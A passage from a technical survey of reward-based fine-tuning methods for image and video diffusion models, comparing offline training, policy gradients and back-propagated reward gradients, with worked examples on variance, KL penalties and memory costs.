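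The training can also change what a picture shows. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT-LV, which passes each gradient through only one denoising step, to train a model on a combination of PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the original Stable Diffusion produced a faithful image less than half the time, while the tuned model almost always did.

The last-step gradient leads to a better model even though it approximates the full gradient poorly. Clark and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient for $K=1$ and those for larger $K$, and found that it was close to 90 degrees once $K$ exceeded 30.

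Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues ran a similar test on AlignProp, switching off the LoRA for ten steps at a time. Switching it off during early steps mostly changed what the picture showed, while doing so during late steps mostly changed the fine detail. AlignProp's gradients reach the early steps, so its LoRA may have learned adjustments specific to them, whereas a DRaFT-1 model has to reuse in those steps what it learned at the end.

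### Video

The case for reward gradients is stronger for video than for images, but the practical difficulties are also greater. A clip contains many times more values than an image, each rollout takes longer, and in 2023 there was no established reward model for human preferences about video.

*InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shortens the rollout by treating reward training as a kind of editing. It uses about 20 captioned clips for each of 45 animals, taken from the data used to pretrain ModelScopeT2V, an open text-to-video model. For each update, noise is added to a real clip until only its rough structure is left, and the model then denoises it. At a noise level of 0.6, this takes 12 denoising steps instead of 20. The gradient passes through only the last step, as in DRaFT-1. Each training video therefore mixes fixed and fresh data, because its rough layout comes from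 a stored clip and its details come from the current model.

For the reward, they applied HPSv2 to single frames. Scoring the frames densely made the motion less smooth, so they divided each 16-frame clip into four segments and scored one random frame from each. A plain average of the four scores still led to twitching shapes and flickering colours. Their remedy was to multiply each frame's score by a factor that falls with its distance from the middle of the clip:

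$$f_i=e^{-\lambda\,|k_i-F/2|}$$

where $k_i$ is the frame's number, $F$ the number of frames, and $\lambda=1$. The middle frame has a weight of 1, its neighbours 0.37, and a frame four places away only 0.02. In effect, the reward judges a few frames at the centre of the clip, and the model's pretraining has to keep the rest consistent with them.

VADER, the method of Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, starts from pure noise and needs prompts but no clips. It also back-propagates through one denoising step, and saves more memory by decoding and scoring only a random selection of frames. An image reward could in theory make every frame the same, since nothing in it favours movement. The researchers didn't see this happen, which they credit to the pretrained model. In 100 comparisons for each question, people preferred VADER's clips to those of the untuned ModelScope model 79% of the time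 for quality and 61% for match to the prompt.

They also used rewards that score several frames together. One came from an action classifier. For "a person eating donuts", the classifier often labelled the original model's clips as baking cookies. After tuning, the face was clearer and the donuts had colourful sprinkles, which distinguished them from cookies. Another reward measured how well a network could predict some parts of a clip from others. This reward helped when they extended Stable Video Diffusion's clips to three times their usual length by repeatedly feeding in the last frame. Previously, this procedure had distorted objects more with each extension.

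Generators that need only a few steps avoid much of the problem. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, added rewards to consistency distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to jump from any point of a slower teacher's rollout straight to the finished video. The distillation loss requires the student to make that jump anyway, so they decoded the result and scored it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}-\beta_{\text{img}}\,J_{\text{img}}-\beta_{\text{vid}}\,J_{\text{vid}}$$

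$J_{\text{img}}$ is the HPSv2.1 score of six random frames, and $J_{\text{vid}}$ comes from a model that compares the whole clip with the prompt. The gradient passes through a single network call, as in ReFL, but distillation trains the student to be accurate in that one call even at high noise.

On VBench, a set of automatic tests for video models, the teacher VideoCrafter2 scored 80.44. A student trained by distillation alone scored 73.97 with four steps, and the T2V-Turbo student scored 81.01. The rewards therefore more than made up for the quality lost in the speed-up. Human evaluators also preferred T2V-Turbo's four-step videos to the teacher's 50-step ones.

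More recent work changes the reward model instead. ReFL can apply its reward only at late denoising steps because its reward model works only on finished images. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) replaces it with one built from a video generator, which can score partly denoised latents. Training can then apply the reward at any step and skip the decoder, which uses a lot of memory for high-resolution video. Like the original ReFL, the method alternates reward updates with ordinary training on good clips. SURE-ReFL, from *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), also scores latents but gives less weight to uncertain predictions. Its tests covered video and three image generators, including Z-Image-Turbo.

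### Use in a released model

ByteDance's technical report on its video generator, *Seedance 1.0* (2025), gives the clearest account of reward gradients in a commercial system. During training, the developers simulate the normal sampling process and predict the finished video directly once the reward models can assess it adequately. They then maximise a combination of three rewards. A vision-language model scores the match to the prompt and the stability of shapes, a second model scores motion, and a third scores the visual appeal of key frames. The method closely resembles ReFL, although the report doesn't give the number of steps or the depth of the gradient.

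According to ByteDance, this approach was more efficient and more effective than DPO and two online policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. The claim is notable because the company could choose any of these methods, but the report gives no figures with it. Seedance 1.0 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboards for both text-to-video and image-to-video in June 2025, but the ranking reflects the whole system, including its data and pretraining, so it is weak evidence for the reward method.

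The developers trained in several rounds and updated the reward models between rounds, which they found more stable than updating them continuously. They also reduced the number of denoising steps in the separate model that upscales the clips to high resolution, then applied the rewards to that model.

Seedance also uses offline training. A language model first rewrites each user's prompt as a detailed caption, and ByteDance tuned this model with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

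## Fixed or fresh samples, reward scores or reward gradients

Offline training and back-propagation differ in the source of their samples and in their training signal. A developer can change either one without the other, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

| | Reward scores or rankings | Reward gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Reward-weighted regression, filtering, DPO | Diffusion-QL, in robot control |
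| Fresh samples | Online policy gradients such as DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO | ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp |

Reviews often use only one of these divisions. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* separates methods that differentiate through the sampler from those that approximate a policy gradient. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) separates DPO from the online method GRPO based on where their samples come from.

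Online policy gradient methods train on fresh samples, as ReFL does, but use reward scores, as reward-weighted regression does. Comparing them with both methods can help show whether an advantage of ReFL over reward-weighted regression comes from the new images or from the reward gradient.

### How online policy gradients work

A policy gradient needs the probability of what the generator did. That is impractical to compute for a finished image but easy for a single denoising step, because a sampler that adds noise draws each half-finished image from a Gaussian:

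$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Black and colleagues therefore treat denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the situation consists of the prompt, the time and the current image $x_t$, and the decision is the next image $x_{t-1}$. The reward arrives only at the end. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), follows the gradient

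$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right]$$

The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it doesn't need a gradient of its own. For a Gaussian step, each term of the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\epsilon'$$

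where $\epsilon'$ is the noise that the sampler happened to add. The noise acts as a random trial change to the picture. If the finished image scores well, the update moves the network's prediction towards that change, and over many rollouts the helpful changes should stand out from the rest.

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so one version of DDPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the weights differ from those that generated the images. DDPO corrects for this by multiplying each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the old ones. It also clips the ratio to keep the weights from moving too far on one batch. This version did slightly better than the one that uses each batch once.

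DDPO also beat reward-weighted regression with the same number of reward evaluations. Both methods generated new images between rounds and used only the images' reward scores, so the result compares ways of using scores rather than fixed and fresh samples.

In another test, the reward came from LLaVA, a vision-language model, which described each image. A second program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Black and colleagues trained on animals doing three activities, such as washing dishes, and the improvement carried over to prompts about taking an exam.

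### A worked example

A generator that produces a single number is enough to show what each choice changes. Let its output be $x=\theta+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\theta$ starts at 0. The learned reward is $x$, but what people really value is $x-x^2/4$. The two nearly agree for small outputs, and then the true value peaks at $x=2$ and falls while the learned reward keeps rising. On average, the generator's true value is

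$$\theta-\frac{\theta^2+1}{4}$$

This is −0.25 at the start and reaches its maximum of 0.75 at $\theta=2$.

The target of offline exponential weighting is the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{x/\beta}$, which here is a Gaussian with mean $1/\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the target is $\theta=1$, with an expected true value of 0.5. With 100 stored samples, the fitted $\theta$ typically differs from 1 by about 0.2.

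At $\beta=0.1$, the target is 10, but the fitted $\theta$ is a weighted average of the stored samples, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With 100 samples, the fit stalls near 2.5. A bigger set hardly helps, because only about one draw in $10^{23}$ exceeds 10.

Back-propagation keeps moving $\theta$ because the learned reward has a slope of 1 everywhere, so every step of size 0.1 raises $\theta$ by 0.1. Without a penalty, $\theta$ passes the best point after 20 steps. After 40 steps the true value is back where it started, and after 100 steps $\theta$ is 10 and the true value is −15.25. The learned reward rises at the same rate throughout, so it can't be used to detect when the true value starts to fall.

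Now add a KL penalty. The divergence between the tuned and original generators is $\theta^2/2$, so the objective and its slope are

$$\theta-\frac{\beta\,\theta^2}{2},\qquad 1-\beta\,\theta$$

The slope reaches zero at $\theta=1/\beta$. At $\beta=1$, back-propagation stops at $\theta=1$, exactly where offline weighting was heading.

| Method | Final $\theta$ | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | −0.25 |
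| Offline weighting, $\beta=1$ | about 1 | 0.5 |
| Offline weighting, $\beta=0.1$, 100 samples | about 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Back-propagation, KL penalty of strength 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Back-propagation, no penalty, 100 steps | 10 | −15.25 |

The penalty sets the target, and the family of methods determines how reliably training reaches it. Reaching the target reliably helps only if the target is good. The offline run at $\beta=0.1$ has the best true value in the table because it stopped far from its target. By luck, its samples ran out close to the point where the learned reward goes wrong. Back-propagation with the same penalty would eventually have reached the target of 10.

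### Variance, and what a baseline does

An online policy gradient has the same target as back-propagation but a much noisier signal. In the example, its estimate of the gradient from one sample is the reward times the slope of the log-probability:

$$x\,(x-\theta)=\theta\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2$$

The policy gradient estimate has the correct average, 1, but its variance is $\theta^2+2$. The reward gradient is exactly 1 for every sample, so its variance is zero. Reducing the policy gradient's typical error to 0.1 takes 200 samples at $\theta=0$ and 10,200 at $\theta=10$. With a KL penalty of strength 1, steps of 0.1 and one new sample per step, policy gradient training eventually leaves $\theta$ fluctuating around 1 with a typical error of 0.4. Averaging 16 samples per step reduces that error to 0.1.

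The variance is zero only because the reward is a straight line. If the developer could train on the true value instead, its slope, $1-x/2$, would have a variance of 0.25 across samples. The score-based estimate would still have a much higher variance, 2.9 at $\theta=0$.

Larger outputs widen the gap because, as with the five-legged dog, a score doesn't show which part of the output produced it. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 independent numbers and the reward depends on only one of them. The reward gradient is zero for the other 999, but the score-based estimate is zero for them only on average. In any one sample, their combined noise is about 32 times as large as the useful signal.

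Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward changes the estimate to $(x-b)(x-\theta)$, which still averages 1 but has variance $(\theta-b)^2+2$. The best constant baseline here is the generator's average reward, $b=\theta$, which lowers the variance to 2. A poor baseline leaves most of the noise in place, which mattered a great deal when researchers moved to larger sets of prompts.

### Tests of fixed against fresh samples

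A fixed set of images becomes less useful as the generator changes, because the images no longer resemble what it produces, a mismatch called distribution shift. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by comparing online training with supervised reward-weighted training on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

DPOK is a policy-gradient method like DDPO, with a KL penalty summed over the denoising steps. When the steps are Gaussian with equal variance, each term of the penalty is a scaled squared distance between the tuned and original networks' predictions. Fan and colleagues also penalized drift in the supervised method to make the comparison fairer.

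The DPOK paper trained a separate model for each of four prompts, which tested colour (a green rabbit), composition (a cat with a dog), counting (four wolves) and location (a dog on the moon). The reward was ImageReward, and both methods used 20,000 images. The supervised method used images from the original generator, while DPOK generated its images during training.

The online models scored higher on ImageReward. Eight raters compared sets of four images, drawn from 160 per method, and consistently preferred the online models for both image quality and how well the images matched the prompt. The supervised models often produced oversaturated images, and their aesthetic scores sometimes fell below the original generator's.

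Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to online training's use of new images. The reward model can score images that the original generator would rarely make, and the KL penalty applies to the images the generator currently produces. In their supervised runs, the penalty made images look better but generally lowered the reward.

This evidence is limited because it comes from only four prompts and the two methods had different targets. The supervised loss weights each stored image by its reward, so its target is one modest reweighting of the original generator's output, while DPOK keeps raising the reward until the KL penalty balances it. In the worked example, that would be like comparing two methods at different values of $\beta$.

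Deng, Wang and colleagues, in *PRDP*, ran a cleaner test, with the same loss on fixed and fresh samples. PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction) uses the same cancellation as DPO but keeps the scores. For two rollouts $a$ and $b$ from the same prompt, the ideal generator satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x^a_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^a_{0:T}|c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^b_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^b_{0:T}|c)}=\frac{r(c,x^a_0)-r(c,x^b_0)}{\beta}$$

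and the loss is the squared difference between the two sides. PRDP stores whole rollouts, so it can compute these log-ratios exactly, without Diffusion-DPO's approximations. It also limits how far one batch can move the generator. Without that limit, the pictures soon turned into noise.

Deng and colleagues compared offline and online training with the same number of scored images and updates, using prompts that covered 45 animals. For the offline run, they generated 51,200 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored them once. For the online run, they generated and scored 512 new images in each of 100 rounds. With both HPSv2 and PickScore, the online run matched the offline run's final reward after about ten rounds and kept improving.

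Both runs had the same ideal generator, so this is good evidence that fresh samples let training get closer to its target. But Deng and colleagues measured only the reward used in training, so the test doesn't show how much more people would like the images.

### Why policy gradients failed on large prompt sets

On the same 45 animals, DDPO did almost as well as PRDP, raising the average HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.340, compared with PRDP's 0.347. Deng and colleagues then trained both methods on more than 100,000 varied prompts. On a sample of the training prompts, PRDP raised the score from 0.269 to 0.318, while DDPO lowered it to 0.246. Some of DDPO's images were unrelated to the prompt, and others were just noise.

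An appendix to *PRDP* (2024) gives a likely cause. DDPO normally uses the average of each prompt's past rewards as the baseline for that prompt. Training used 512 randomly chosen prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, so each of the 100,000 prompts came up only about five times. That was too few for a good average, so DDPO used the average over all the prompts in the batch instead.

In the worked example, the generator's average reward is 5 on an easy prompt and −5 on a hard one. The shared baseline is 0, which raises the variance of each gradient estimate from 2 to 27. Nearly every image for the easy prompt counts as a success and nearly every image for the hard one as a failure, regardless of what the network did well or badly.

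Deng and colleagues tested the explanation by switching off the per-prompt baseline on the 45 animal prompts, and DDPO became unstable there too. They still call the explanation a conjecture, but the test supports it well. PRDP avoids the problem because it only compares images for the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out.

Researchers disagree about how many prompts DDPO and DPOK can handle before training becomes unstable. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, describe both methods as unstable beyond small datasets and give fewer than 100 prompts as an example. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) also describes large, varied prompt sets as the main obstacle for both methods. However, Black and colleagues had trained DDPO on 398 prompts. Fan and colleagues trained DPOK on 183, using a separate network's prediction of the expected reward as a baseline, and raised the average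 ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58.

### Comparing images within a group

Later methods generate several images for each prompt in the same batch, so a baseline is always available. The standard version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for text models. With $G$ images for a prompt, the advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

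Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. GRPO then uses the advantage in place of the reward in a clipped policy gradient like DDPO's.

Flow models usually sample without adding noise, so a policy gradient has no trial changes to learn from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise in a way that in theory leaves the distribution of images unchanged at every noise level. A step of size $h$ becomes

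$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon'$$

The expression $x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. The new sampler removes a little more of that noise than usual to make up for the fresh noise it adds at the end. The model learned slowly when the sampler added too little fresh noise, but too much made the images so poor that they earned no reward.

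Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, using a reward based on an object detector and simple rules. Training covered 60 kinds of object, and the score on 20 kinds left out of training rose from 64% to 90%. The model was trained to draw two to four objects, but its accuracy for five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed reward-weighted regression and DPO, including versions of both that kept generating new images, so fresh samples alone don't explain its advantage.

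In the Flow-GRPO experiments, a KL penalty kept image quality close to the original model's. Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval both with and without the penalty. On DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, the original model scored 4.07, the model trained with the penalty 4.01, and the one trained without it 2.77. Training took longer with the penalty.

Xue and colleagues trained models with DanceGRPO, a similar method, on more than 10,000 prompts. They start every image in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. They also leave out the KL penalty, which they report made little difference. But when they trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561, which suggests caution about omitting the penalty. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised the score to 0.687, so the second reward may have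 partly substituted for the penalty.

Xue and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with methods from three of the four cells in the table, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. The original model scored 0.239, DPO 0.241, DDPO 0.297, ReFL 0.357 and DanceGRPO 0.365. The gap between the two policy-gradient methods, DDPO and DanceGRPO, is much larger than the gap between DanceGRPO and ReFL. In this test, a score-based method with well-controlled variance did as well as one that used reward gradients. However, Xue and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the evaluation used the same reward as the training.

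Groups don't remove all the noise. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025), a study of image generators that produce one token at a time, found that larger groups gave better advantage estimates and steadier updates, though the model generalised slightly less well. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes another problem, credit assignment. Only the finished image receives a reward, so the reward doesn't show which denoising steps deserve credit, and DanceGRPO gives every step the same advantage. *PCPO* (2025), which changes how credit is shared between steps, produced more varied images than DDPO at the same reward, but it also collapsed when training pushed the reward extremely high.

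Some methods fall between fixed and fresh samples. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier versions of the generator and corrects for the mismatch with probability ratios, as DDPO does within a batch. The correction works only for small changes to the generator, because unequal ratios reduce the effective sample size just as unequal reward weights do. In the worked example, the effective sample size of images from an old generator is 99% of their actual number after $\theta$ has moved by 0.1, but only 37% after it has moved by 1.

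### Reward gradients from fixed data

The remaining cell of the table comes from robot control, where trying new actions can be slow or dangerous. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) introduced Diffusion-QL before ReFL or DRaFT appeared. Diffusion-QL learns from a fixed record of situations, actions, rewards and the situations that followed.

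A diffusion model takes the situation $s$ in place of a prompt and turns noise into an action $a$. A second network, the critic $Q$, learns from the record to predict the total future reward of an action. The diffusion model then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(\theta)-\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\;a\sim p_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the recorded actions. The second passes the critic's gradient back through every denoising step. The situations come from the record, but the second term's actions are new samples from the current model, so the table's row is labelled "fixed data" rather than "fixed samples".

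The imitation term is necessary because a critic often overrates actions that aren't in the recorded data. Without this term, the model would learn to choose those actions, and the critic's error would go uncorrected because offline training never tries them out. In a small test with four clusters of recorded actions, Diffusion-QL found the best cluster, while three earlier methods settled on poor actions or failed to concentrate on the best ones.

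Diffusion-QL averaged 88.0 on nine walking and running tasks from D4RL, a standard set of simulated control tasks. The best earlier method averaged 77.6 and pure imitation 51.9. On simulated kitchen tasks, the corresponding scores were 69.0, 53.3 and 38.4. Wang and colleagues took the earlier methods' scores from published papers, so the set-ups may differ somewhat.

Diffusion-QL has almost the same structure as ReFL. Both combine a denoising loss on stored data with a reward gradient on new outputs, and ReFL's prompt, image and reward model correspond to Diffusion-QL's situation, action and critic. Like the critic, ReFL's reward model learned from a fixed record, in its case one of human judgements, and nobody judges the new images during training. In robot control, "offline" usually means no new contact with the real world, and by that definition ReFL would count as offline too.

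Distribution shift therefore affects both families. In offline weighting and DPO, the generator learns from images it no longer produces. Back-propagation and online policy gradients avoid this by using fresh samples, but that can worsen the shift for the reward model, which may be scoring images unlike any that people judged. Developers can reduce the reward model's shift by collecting new judgements as the generator changes, and ByteDance's updates to Seedance's reward models between rounds may have helped in this way.

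Back-propagating through the whole rollout was practical for Diffusion-QL because its network was small and five denoising steps were enough for its tasks. Image generators use far larger networks and often take 50 steps.

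## The memory cost and instability of long gradients

A sampler can run 50 denoising steps in little memory because each step needs only the current latent, so the network's other intermediate values can be discarded. Back-propagation needs many of those values, because it uses the inputs to each layer from the forward pass, called activations, to compute how the layer's weights should change. Each denoising step produces its own set of activations, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps the gradient passes through.

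Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate the memory cost for Stable Diffusion. Ordinary training takes about 20 GB for a batch of one image, and chaining 50 steps would take about 1 TB, more than 12 times the memory of an 80 GB graphics card. The 1 TB estimate is 50 times 20 GB, which is probably too high because part of the 20 GB holds the weights and optimiser state, which are stored only once. But even a fifth of 1 TB wouldn't fit on one card.

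Training a LoRA instead of the whole network halves the memory needed to about 500 GB, since the optimiser then tracks roughly 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million. Gradient checkpointing reduces it to 15 GB, which is less than ordinary training of the whole network uses for a single step.

### Gradient checkpointing

Checkpointing works because the network can recompute its activations from its input. During the forward pass, the card saves only the latent that enters each denoising step. The backward pass goes through the steps in reverse. At each one, it loads the saved latent, reruns the network to recover the activations, computes the gradient from them, and deletes them. At any moment the card holds one step's activations and 50 latents. A Stable Diffusion latent for a 512 by 512 image contains 16,384 numbers, so all 50 take up about 3 MB.

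Checkpointing adds one network call for every differentiated step. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, a full gradient through 50 steps takes the equivalent of 150 network calls without checkpointing and 200 with it, a third more. Prabhudesai and colleagues report a larger increase, saying that their approach doubles the computation in a training step. By either count, the backward passes take the larger share of the computation. DRaFT-1 needs the equivalent of only 52 calls in all.

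They also tried EDICT, a sampler whose steps can run in reverse. It took twice as long as checkpointing and reached a lower reward.

How much memory checkpointing saves seems to depend on the implementation. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) applied checkpointing to every method they compared in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, but AlignProp still used so much more memory than the others that they had to split each of its batches in two.

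### Why long gradients explode

Checkpointing computes exactly the same gradient as before, so it does nothing about the second problem, which is the gradient's size. On its way back from the finished image, the reward gradient passes through each denoising step by multiplication with that step's Jacobian, the matrix that records how every number in the step's output responds to every number in its input. For a flow model taking a step of size $h$, the Jacobian is

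$$J_t=I-h\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\partial x_t}$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the gradient back unchanged, and the second part stretches or shrinks it depending on how strongly the network's output changes with its input. These changes compound over the steps. If every Jacobian lengthens the gradient by 10%, it is 2.6 times as long after ten steps and 117 times as long after 50. At 20% per step, the factor after 50 steps is about 9,100. If every step shrinks the gradient by 10%, about half a percent of it is left after 50 steps.

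The compounding also skews how much each denoising step contributes to an update, because the weight gradient is a sum with one term per step. If the terms would otherwise have the same size and direction, 10% growth per step means that the first ten steps supply 62% of the sum and the last ten supply 1.4%. This may be why Clark and colleagues found the full gradient nearly perpendicular to the last-step gradient.

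Clark and colleagues measured an increase in the gradient's length with the truncation depth $K$, and Wu and colleagues measured a steep rise from about $K=15$. A common remedy is gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a threshold. Clark and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1,000. With gradients through all 50 steps, a threshold of 0.001 helped training a great deal, while 1,000 held it back. With gradients through only the last step, the threshold made almost no difference, as one would expect if there was nothing to clip.

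However, clipping didn't close the gap between long and short gradients. It scales the whole sum by one factor, so the terms from the late steps shrink too, and the oversized terms stay just as large relative to them. A very large gradient is also a poor guide to all but tiny changes, because a slight change to the early noise would alter the image a lot, and the gradient provides little information about how to improve the altered image.

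### The dispute over K

Despite these problems with long gradients, researchers don't fully agree on using short ones. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone unstable, while Clark and colleagues got the most reward per unit of computation from it. Prabhudesai and colleagues found it clearly worse than backpropagating through more steps. The table shows HPSv2 scores from the Clark and Prabhudesai papers, with Prabhudesai's on a scale ten times larger.

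| Truncation depth $K$ | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.2695 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 0.3467 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 0.3500 | – |
| 10 | 0.3431 | 3.14 |
| 30 | 0.3116 | – |
| 50 | 0.3033 | collapsed |
| Random, 0 to 50 | – | 3.30 |

Always differentiating through all 50 steps was the worst choice in both columns. The DRaFT column also has its best fixed depth at 5, though the gain over $K=1$ is only 0.003 and requires at least 15% more computation per image. In a separate test with an aesthetic reward, Clark and colleagues saw performance fall once $K$ passed 10. The columns conflict between $K=1$ and $K=10$, where one falls slightly and the other rises a lot.

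Training length is the most likely explanation. Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT for 10,000 updates, while Prabhudesai and colleagues compared their AlignProp runs after 100 epochs, at a learning rate five times higher. On a common scale, DRaFT's $K=1$ run gained 0.077 over the original model, while AlignProp's gained 0.017. AlignProp gained 0.056 with random depth, which is still less than DRaFT gained with $K=1$. The comparison is loose because the prompts and base models differed a little, but AlignProp's $K=1$ run seems to have stopped long before reaching the highest reward it could.

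Comparing the runs by epoch also leaves out a difference in computation. With random depth, an update differentiates through 25 steps on average and takes the equivalent of about 125 network calls, against 52 for $K=1$. For the same computation, the $K=1$ run could have made 2.4 times as many updates.

Random depth also differs from a fixed large $K$, and Clark and colleagues didn't test it. About a fifth of AlignProp's updates go back ten steps or fewer, so the model still gets some short, stable gradients among the long ones.

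Wu and colleagues ran the closest to a neutral test, training each method for two hours on four A100 GPUs. On HPSv2.1, DRaFT-LV scored 39.0, DRaFT with $K=10$ scored 37.6 and AlignProp scored 34.0. These results support Clark and colleagues' claim about compute efficiency, but the test was slightly unfair to AlignProp because every method used the same learning rate, one-fiftieth of what Prabhudesai and colleagues had chosen for AlignProp.

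Clark and colleagues avoided the instability that Xu and colleagues saw, but clipping can't be the reason, since loosening the threshold a million-fold hardly changed their last-step runs. LoRA is a more likely explanation because it limits how far the weights can move. In AlignProp's tests, LoRA also reached a higher reward than training the whole network (3.30 against 3.09). Later researchers trained DRaFT-LV on several larger generators and got rewards close to ReFL's, so the instability looks specific to the original ReFL set-up.

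These tests don't show whether short gradients are enough for every reward. HPSv2 scores rise with richer colour and finer detail, which the late steps control. Wu and colleagues therefore added a reward for mirror symmetry, which depends on the layout of the whole picture. Their measure of asymmetry ended between 0.72 and 0.79 for every version of ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, and none learned to make symmetrical images. AlignProp's gradients do reach the early steps, but that doesn't help much if the gradients there are bad or the updates are too slow.

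### DRTune: cutting the chain at the network's input

Wu and colleagues' own method, DRTune, got the asymmetry down to 0.055. It changes one thing about the backward pass. A denoising step uses the current latent twice, once as the starting point that it adjusts and once as the input to the network. DRTune applies a stop-gradient (written sg) to the second use. For a flow model, the step becomes

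$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta\big(\mathrm{sg}(x_t),t,c\big)$$

The forward pass gives the same image as before. In the backward pass, the Jacobian loses its second term, leaving only $I$, so the reward gradient reaches every step at its original size, however long the rollout is. In a diffusion model, each step multiplies the gradient by a known number instead of 1, but there is still no product of network Jacobians.

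This also makes the steps independent of one another. The gradient no longer has to pass through the network at step 10 to reach step 40, so a developer can train step 40 and skip step 10. DRTune trains a few evenly spaced steps with a random offset and, like ReFL, stops the rollout early and scores a one-step estimate. Training about a tenth of the steps, or five out of 50, worked best.

DRTune's gradient leaves out how a change at an early step affects the network's output at later steps. If an early step moves a dog to the left, the later steps will draw its fur and shadow in the new place, but the gradient doesn't include that effect. The omission seems tolerable, since DRTune reached 40.6 on HPSv2.1 in the two-hour test, the highest score of any method tested. With the same stop-gradient, DRaFT could train through all 50 steps, which had failed without it, and AlignProp needed only about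 half as many updates to reach a similar reward.

Wu and colleagues also tuned SDXL this way, training three of its 25 steps. On 400 prompts, with three people judging each, the tuned model beat the original 69% of the time. They stopped that run early because long training kept raising the score while the images got worse.

### Direct-Align: starting from an image whose noise is known

DRTune still has to score a one-step estimate, and early in a rollout those estimates are bad. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, get around this by working backwards from a finished image. They generate an image $x_0$ without storing anything for back-propagation, then add noise $\epsilon$ that they have drawn themselves. Because they know the noise, they could subtract it and get the image back exactly. Instead they subtract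 most of it and let the network supply the small remainder, $\delta$:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\delta\,\hat\epsilon_\theta-(t-\delta)\,\epsilon}{1-t}=x_0+\frac{\delta\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\theta)}{1-t}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Setting $\delta=t$ gives the ordinary one-step estimate, which multiplies the network's error by 19 at $t=0.95$, where the latent is almost pure noise. With $\delta=0.025$ the factor is 0.5, so the reward model gets a recognisable picture even at the start of denoising. The gradient passes through one network call.

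The method, Direct-Align, repeats this at several noise levels for each image and gives the late, nearly clean levels less weight. It shares a weakness with Diffusion-DPO, since adding random noise to a finished image doesn't recover the latents that led to it. Like DRTune, it also leaves out how later steps would respond.

Shen and colleagues combine Direct-Align with semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO), a new way of using the reward. They score the same image twice, first adding desired words such as "Realistic photo" to the prompt, then adding undesired words such as "CG Render" instead. The reward is the first score minus the second. If the reward model adds 0.02 to both scores because the image has saturated reds, the subtraction removes that bias.

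The two parts differed greatly in importance. For each of 500 prompts, five annotators rated images from FLUX.1-dev and several tuned versions of it.

| Method | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 8.2% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |
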